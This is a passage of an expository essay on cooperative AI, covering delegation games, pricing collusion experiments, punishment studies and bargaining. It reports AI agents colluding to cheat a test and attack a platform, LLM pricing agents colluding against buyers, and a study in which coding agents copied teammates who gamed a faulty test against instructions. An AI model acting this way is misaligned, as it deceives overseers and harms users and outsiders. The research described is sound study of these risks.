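Agents can also work together against the interests of the people who deploy them and of outsiders. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had helped one another cheat in a test in July 2026 and that 700 had joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

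*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) provides a way to analyse such failures. In a delegation game, each principal has one agent, and only the agents act. Each combination of actions has one set of payoffs for the agents and another for the principals. Agents can therefore do well by their own standards while their principals do badly.

In their example, two driverless cars each choose between a motorway and a road along the beach. Suppose also that the passengers are friends who want to travel together, while the cars care only about speed and traffic. The cars' payoffs below come from the paper, and the friends' payoffs are added for illustration:

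| Routes | Cars' payoffs | Friends' payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both take the motorway | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| One takes each route | 6 on the motorway, 2 by the beach | 0, 0 |
| Both take the beach road | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A selfish car does better on the motorway whatever the other car does, so two selfish cars both take it, and the friends happen to get their best outcome. Cars that are better at cooperating can avoid the traffic by splitting up. If they use a shared coin to decide which car takes the motorway, each averages 4 instead of 3, but the friends travel separately and get 0 instead of 3.

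If the cars had wanted what their passengers wanted, better cooperation could not have separated the friends. Sourbut and colleagues therefore measure alignment separately from cooperation. In total they use four measures:

- **Individual alignment:** how similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's.
- **Individual capability:** how well an agent responds to what the others do, judged by its own preferences.
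- **Collective alignment:** how similar the agents' preferences are to one another.
- **Collective capability:** how much of the possible joint welfare the agents achieve together, beyond what they would get in their worst equilibrium.

They prove that these measures can vary independently. For any values of three of them, the fourth can still take any value from 0 to 1, depending on the game. So the fact that a group of agents cooperates well doesn't by itself show whose interests they serve.

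Perfect alignment and perfect cooperation guarantee a Pareto-efficient outcome for the principals, but not the highest joint welfare. Suppose that one option gives the first principal 2 and the second nothing, while another gives the first nothing and the second 5. If the first agent's payoffs are ten times its principal's and the second agent's are equal to its principal's, the agents compare 20 with 5 and choose the first option. Each agent ranks the options exactly as its principal does, but the principals' total is 2 instead of 5. To avoid this, the agents must also give their principals' interests the right relative weights.

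Their main theorem puts an upper limit on the joint welfare that principals lose. If the agents' and principals' payoffs have the same relative scale, the limit is the sum of one term that grows with the misalignment between agents and principals and another that grows with the joint welfare the agents fail to achieve for themselves. Better cooperation lowers the limit by reducing the second term, but the actual loss can still rise, as it does for the friends.

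Sourbut and colleagues also generated random games with about ten outcomes each. They varied one measure at a time while holding the others at 0.9, and the principals' average welfare rose with each measure. Alignment mattered more than capability in these small games. Principals whose agents are already well aligned can therefore reasonably expect to benefit from better cooperation, though random games may not resemble the situations real agents face.

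The framework counts the principals' welfare but not that of people who have no agent in the game. If a cartel's pricing agents were perfectly aligned with the sellers and cooperated perfectly, both the alignment and the cooperation would make buyers worse off.

### Choosing which skills to develop

One reply to these concerns is differential progress, the grantmaking principle mentioned earlier. In a 2022 Cooperative AI Foundation seminar, *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI*, Clifton and Sammy Martin argued for favouring skills that robustly raise social welfare over those that are dangerously "dual-use", meaning useful for harm as well as good.

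This reply accepts much of the criticism of the broad-competence hypothesis. If researchers can identify which cooperative skills are beneficial, it no longer matters whether such skills are beneficial on average. Clifton and Martin presented ways to define and measure the beneficial ones, but described the work as early-stage.

Dafoe and colleagues had already suggested some candidates. One is skill at "cheap talk", meaning messages that are free to send and not binding, because an agent that gains nothing from listening can ignore them. Others are trusted mediators, reputation systems, hardware that can verify an agent's observations, and contracts that need everyone's consent.

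These candidates may favour cooperation over coercion, but they do much less to protect outsiders. Ignoring cheap talk between sellers doesn't help buyers, who still pay the resulting price. A mediator could help sellers agree on that price, verified sales records could expose any seller who secretly cut it, and a cartel agreement has the consent of everyone who signs it. Even a safe Pareto improvement is safe only for the parties to the bargain. If two sellers adopted a fallback that spared them a price war, their customers would lose the low prices.

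A skill should therefore help agents cooperate more than it helps them coerce, and it should not help a group profit at outsiders' expense. The second condition is harder to meet, because almost anything that lets a group act together can be used against people outside it. The ability to work out what outsiders want might be an exception, but only in an agent that gives their interests some weight, which is a propensity rather than a capability.

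The Cooperative AI Foundation says in its research priorities that it is particularly likely to fund definitions and metrics that separate desirable uses of a capability from undesirable ones. It also gave Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University 639,830 Swedish kronor for a 2025–2026 project to measure AI systems' coercive capabilities, some of which are also essential for cooperation. The need for such work suggests that nobody yet has a reliable list of safe capabilities.

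A beginner's guide by one of the Foundation's employees, also called *Cooperative AI*, offers a more modest defence. It accepts that understanding, communication and commitment are potentially dangerous, but points out that other AI researchers are developing them anyway. The field's main task would then be to study these skills as they emerge and find ways to encourage good uses and suppress bad ones. This is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't show that making agents more cooperative is beneficial.

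The pricing experiments suggest that it may be easier to identify safe settings than safe skills. Bichler and colleagues got high or competitive prices from similar models by changing what the agents could see. Keppo and colleagues suggest that regulators should limit data-sharing between competitors and encourage variety in pricing algorithms. Lee's results only partly support variety. The market with four different models was good for buyers, but of all the markets tested, the one that combined Gemini and Claude was the most profitable for sellers.

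Telling agents not to collude may not be enough. Lee describes experiments by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion, while an external enforcement mechanism did. But Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion, so the effect of a prompt probably varies with the model and the market. A seller who profits from high prices also has little reason to include such an instruction.

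## What is known about long-term outcomes

No study has observed the long-term effects of cooperative AI. Language-model agents have traded and negotiated for only a few years, and most experiments with them end after a few dozen rounds. The evidence is therefore indirect, and comes from experiments with people, models of evolution, simulated populations of AI agents, and history.

The Stag Hunt shows why long-run outcomes can differ from those of a single encounter. Suppose that members of a large population hunt in random pairs and occasionally copy someone who is doing better. Hunting stag gives a higher payoff than hunting hare only if more than about 55% of the others hunt stag. If 60% hunt stag at the start, the rest gradually copy them until everyone does. If only 50% do, the stag hunters gradually switch to hare. The average payoffs in these two cases are close in the first round,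 at 0.07 and −0.05, but end at 1 and 0. A population that has settled on hare is hard to change, because a lone stag hunter gets −1.2.

Something similar could happen with AI agents. Users may drop agents that earn less than other people's, agents may copy one another's behavior, and companies may build products around whichever arrangement came first. Any of these processes could make cooperation more or less common.

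### Punishment in short and long games

People keep one another cooperating partly by punishing cheats, which leaves both the punisher and the cheat worse off. In earlier experiments of up to ten rounds, punishment made people more cooperative but poorer. *Why punishment is worth it in the end* (Yong, 2008) describes a longer game run by the economists Gächter, Renner and Sefton.

They put 207 people into groups of three that stayed together for either 10 or 50 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens to keep or invest. An invested token paid half a token to each of the three members, so it cost the investor half a token but raised the group's total by half a token. In some groups, players could also give up one token to take three from another member. The option to punish had these effects:

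| Length of game | Change in average contribution | Change in average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds | +3.6 tokens | −4.7 tokens |
| 50 rounds | +9.6 tokens | About +3 tokens |

Each additional token invested adds half a token to average earnings, so the higher contributions in the short games were worth 1.8 tokens per player per round. Earnings still fell by 4.7 tokens, so punishment must have cost about 6.5. In the long games, the higher contributions were worth 4.8 tokens and punishment cost only about 1.8.

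Players who knew they had 50 rounds ahead contributed more and punished less from the start. According to *The benefits of punishment* (2008), the University of Nottingham's account of the experiment, the possibility of punishment was enough to keep most people contributing, so players rarely had to punish anyone.

These players always knew who had cheated. Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, ran a similar 50-round game with 339 students, who could invest all their tokens or none. In half of the versions, a player who contributed had a 10% chance of appearing in the group's records as a free-rider. There was also a strong form of punishment, in which each token spent took six from the target instead of three:

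| Records | Punishment | Average contribution | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | None | 5.59 | 22.80 |
| Accurate | Regular | 12.40 | 23.66 |
| Accurate | Strong | 17.61 | 25.45 |
| Sometimes wrong | None | 4.04 | 22.02 |
| Sometimes wrong | Regular | 9.60 | 19.10 |
| Sometimes wrong | Strong | 16.04 | 23.48 |

When records were sometimes wrong, regular punishment more than doubled contributions, but average earnings fell by about 3 tokens because punishment cost 5.7 tokens and the higher contributions added only 2.8. Players who were punished despite contributing became less likely to contribute in the next round, and groups kept punishing until the end.

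Ambrus and Greiner call this fall in earnings significant, but their comparison of group averages doesn't rule out chance (p = 0.32). The small gain from regular punishment when records were accurate could also be due to chance (p = 0.74). So even 50 rounds don't guarantee the benefit that Gächter and colleagues found.

Retaliation can also cancel out the gains from cooperation. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) reports an experiment in which groups of four played for 30 rounds. Where players could punish only once per round and anonymously, average earnings in the second half were 27.69, compared with 22.67 in groups without punishment. In other groups, players could see who had punished them and strike back. These players contributed more than twice as much as those in groups without punishment, but some of them carried on feuds. Average second-half earnings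 where players could retaliate were 24.34, not significantly higher than in groups without punishment.

AI agents may keep better records than people do, but two traders' agents could still start such a feud over a lost parcel.

Punishment can enforce cooperation that makes the group poorer. In an experiment reported in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (Abbink et al., 2017), every unit a player contributed returned only 0.8 units to the group of four. Players contributed an average of 0.7 units per round without punishment and 3.4 with it, and most of the punishment fell on those who gave little. Over 20 rounds, the additional contributions left each player 10.8 units poorer, not counting losses from the punishments themselves. When the researchers showed other people the rules, more than half rated contributing nothing as inappropriate, although it was best for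 everyone. An AI agent that had learned from people to contribute its share might also contribute when doing so is wasteful, as most of the models in Huynh and colleagues' climate game did when there was no risk to avert.

*The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future* reports an experiment that comes closer to testing long-term outcomes, because it asked people to cooperate for the benefit of later participants. Punishment kept cooperation going for more generations, but the cost of punishing offset the gains, and average earnings were not significantly different with and without punishment.

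### More cooperation with less welfare in models of evolution

*Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) states that models of how outside intervention can promote cooperation have largely overlooked social welfare. These models usually measure how many individuals cooperate. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (Han, Duong and Perc, 2024) compares the number of cooperators with social welfare in a population of 50 whose members play the Prisoner's Dilemma and tend to copy more successful members.

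In their version of the game, a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 2. Some cooperators are also punishers, who give up 1 to reduce the payoff of each defector they meet. Two punishers who meet have a joint payoff of 2, and two defectors have 0. When a punisher meets a defector, their joint payoff would be 1 without the punishment. If the punishment reduces the defector's payoff by 3, it lowers the joint payoff by 4, to −3.

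If half the population are punishers and half are defectors, both types average −0.5 per meeting. Everyone is worse off than if all had defected, even though half the population cooperates. The population does better than under universal defection only if more than three quarters of it are punishers.

In the full model, punishment usually led to more cooperation than rewards did, but rewards led to higher welfare in most cases. Making punishment more damaging for the same cost usually lowered welfare. The welfare advantage of rewards comes partly from the assumption that they can create wealth. A rewarder pays 1 to give a cooperator some other amount, which adds to total wealth whenever that amount is above 1. Cash bonuses don't add to total wealth because they only move money.

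Han and colleagues also modelled an outside institution that pays people to cooperate. In one case, cooperators received only 70% of what the institution spent. Welfare was highest when the reward was about 1.2, although only about half the population then cooperated. Each cooperator adds 1 to total welfare, but paying each one a reward of 1.2 wastes about 0.5. A reward of 2 would attract more cooperators but waste almost 0.9 on each. When the institution instead punished defectors, and did so very efficiently, welfare was highest at about 80% cooperation. The operator of a market for AI agents could therefore lower welfare by insisting on full cooperation, even if nobody outside the market were harmed.

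### Selection in populations of AI agents

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) was among the first studies to apply selection over generations to language models. Each agent started with 10 units. The agents met in random pairs, and one agent in each pair could give units to the other, who received twice the amount given. The best-scoring half survived each generation and passed on advice to the newcomers.

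Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those based on GPT-4o, while agents based on Gemini 1.5 showed no reliable increase. These models are now outdated, and selection may not explain the differences between them. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) notes that Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out that each model tended to drift in one direction whenever it wrote a new strategy, which would happen even if the survivors were chosen at random.

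A much larger study, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, found that selection could be very damaging. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games and turn them into code. Half of the prompts asked for "collective" strategies, which put the group first, and half for "selfish" ones.

In the public goods game, the group's contributions double and everyone shares them equally. In the collective-risk game, every player gets 2 units if at least half the group gives up 1. In the common-pool game, players harvest a resource that runs out if they take too much. Each game lasted 20 rounds, and players could see only how many had cooperated in the previous round.

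Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, who each chose a model and an attitude and were more likely to copy another user who had earned more. After 2,000 generations, the populations had settled at these levels, where 0% is the lowest total payoff possible in the game and 100% the highest:

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
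|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The 23% score for collective risk is close to what a group of 64 would score if nobody contributed, about 24%, so the few who still cooperated achieved almost nothing. A group with no contributors scores above zero because the lowest total in that game occurs when the group falls one contributor short and all the contributions are wasted.

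Larger groups did worse partly because each member loses more by cooperating. In the public goods game, a player who contributes 1 unit gets half of it back in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64. Small groups also differ more from one another. If 40% of users are collective, about one in 40 random groups of four consists entirely of collective users. Such a group does well, and others copy its members. A random group of 64 would almost never consist entirely of collective users.

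The agents in these simulations were anonymous and could not communicate, sign contracts or build reputations. In CoopEval, where agents could use contracts or mediators, selection led to nearly universal cooperation. Willis and colleagues therefore see their results as a reason to build such institutions, and more as an indication of risk than as a forecast.

It also matters whether the population or the group grows. In the climate game, with groups fixed at six players, Huynh and colleagues found that a population of seven or eight agents was already enough to stop selection from favouring the lowest contributor at moderate and high risk, though not when selection was weak. A large market of small groups may therefore sustain cooperation better than one large group sharing a single resource.

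### Habits that spread between agents

Behaviour can also spread without selection, if agents copy one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. Agents could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but the instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test. When they worked alone, 7% of agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated this way, but 94% did after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

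Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. Each network contained one planted agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted correct code. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The controlled tests with smaller teams make it likely that seeing the cheat caused much of this difference.

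Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one set of teams, a single cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In the networks, warnings kept cheating at 12% instead of 30%.

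These experiments show how quickly a norm can spread but are weaker evidence that it lasts. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. In another experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70% compared with 32%). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Bad habits may therefore persist mainly where agents have long memories or keep reading the same records.

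Some models also resist cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Learning readily from teammates may help agents work together, but it also let the cheating spread.

### The argument from history

Dafoe and colleagues support their hypothesis about broad cooperative competence with examples from biological evolution and human history. Single cells gave rise to multicellular bodies, and individuals formed colonies and societies. Human tribes gave way to cities, states, larger states and a global economy. Larger cooperative structures seem to have been more effective than smaller parasitic or rivalrous ones, so Dafoe and colleagues consider it plausible that better cooperation will, on the whole, favour large, inclusive and beneficial arrangements.

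Modern societies provide some support for this. Baumann notes that they have greatly reduced violence through police, courts and strong norms against it. People living under these institutions benefit directly from them, even though the institutions depend partly on coercion.

But a group can be effective without being good for everyone in it. Natural selection favours bodies and colonies that reproduce, whatever happens to their parts. States can grow by conquest as well as by agreement. Suppose two countries each produce 100 units a year. One conquers the other, takes 40 units a year from it, and spends 10 of them on keeping control. The conquerors now have 130 units and the conquered have 60. The resulting state is larger and more powerful, but joint welfare has fallen from 200 to 190, and half the people are much worse off.

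The historical record also has survivorship bias, since the groups that lasted are the easiest to observe today. Some groups that disappeared may have cooperated well among themselves and lost to a neighbour with a better army. To test the argument, historians would have to include these groups and find out what happened to the people the winners absorbed. Dafoe and colleagues give a list of transitions, which isn't enough to test it.

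They also suggest that competition between groups probably drove the major transitions. If so, the trend gives little guidance about a world in which AI systems cooperate globally, because without rival groups to outcompete it, a bad arrangement could last a long time.

### Conflict and compromise in the far future

The largest claims about long-term outcomes concern AI systems far more powerful than today's. Baumann warns that the results could be "disastrous" if AI agents fail to learn to cooperate, especially if conflicts escalate between agents that control safety-critical systems. Clifton's 2020 research agenda on cooperation and conflict addresses the possibility that conflict between advanced systems could destroy much of what is valuable.

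More destructive weapons make a fight worse but also give both sides more reason to settle, so the expected loss doesn't necessarily rise. But if new weapons raised the total cost of the fight in Fearon's example from $40 to $100, two sides that had fought in 10% of disputes would have to fight in fewer than 4% for the average loss to fall. A big enough conflict could also leave nobody to learn from it.

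Such conflicts are therefore a concern only if advanced systems can cause destruction on this scale and still sometimes fail to reach agreements that all of them would prefer. People who expect such systems to be extremely good at cooperating dispute the second condition, and no experiment with current agents can settle it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They argue that even if people and AI systems never share values, bargaining and trade between them could preserve much of what each side cares about.

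Suppose conservationists mainly want to protect life on Earth, while settlers mainly want to build on distant planets. The conservationists value Earth at 90 and the planets at 10, and the settlers value Earth at 10 and the planets at 90. If the two groups split both equally, each gets 50. If they instead agree that the conservationists take Earth and the settlers take the planets, each gets 90, even though they still disagree about what matters.

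How much two groups gain from cooperating depends on how compatible their values are. If both valued Earth at 50 and the other planets at 50, but wanted to use them in incompatible ways, trade would not improve on an equal split. They could still gain by avoiding a war. Their agreement also has to last, which is harder if one group keeps growing stronger and can later demand new terms.

Another condition is the absence of threats. Suppose the settlers can commit to ruining Earth unless the conservationists hand over half of it. The conservationists would rather keep half than lose everything, so they give in. They get 45 and the settlers get 95. This outcome is still Pareto-efficient, because no other division would help the conservationists without hurting the settlers, but joint welfare has fallen from 180 to 140. If the conservationists refuse and the settlers carry out the threat, Earth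 is ruined.

An efficient settlement can also be bad for those with no bargaining power, such as wild animals and people not yet born. Suppose that wild animals would gain 50 if the conservationists managed Earth differently, and the conservationists would lose 5. The animals can't offer anything in return or block the agreement. Leaving things as they are is Pareto-efficient, since any change would make the conservationists worse off. They will make the change only if they give the animals' welfare a weight of more than 0.1 relative to their own, and better bargaining skills won't increase that weight.

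Living people could be left out of a bargain too. Rulers have usually needed their subjects to farm, fight and pay taxes, which gave even the poor something to bargain with. If AI systems did all this work, people without wealth or political power might have nothing that the parties to a bargain needed. How they fared would then depend on their legal rights and on how much those parties cared about them.
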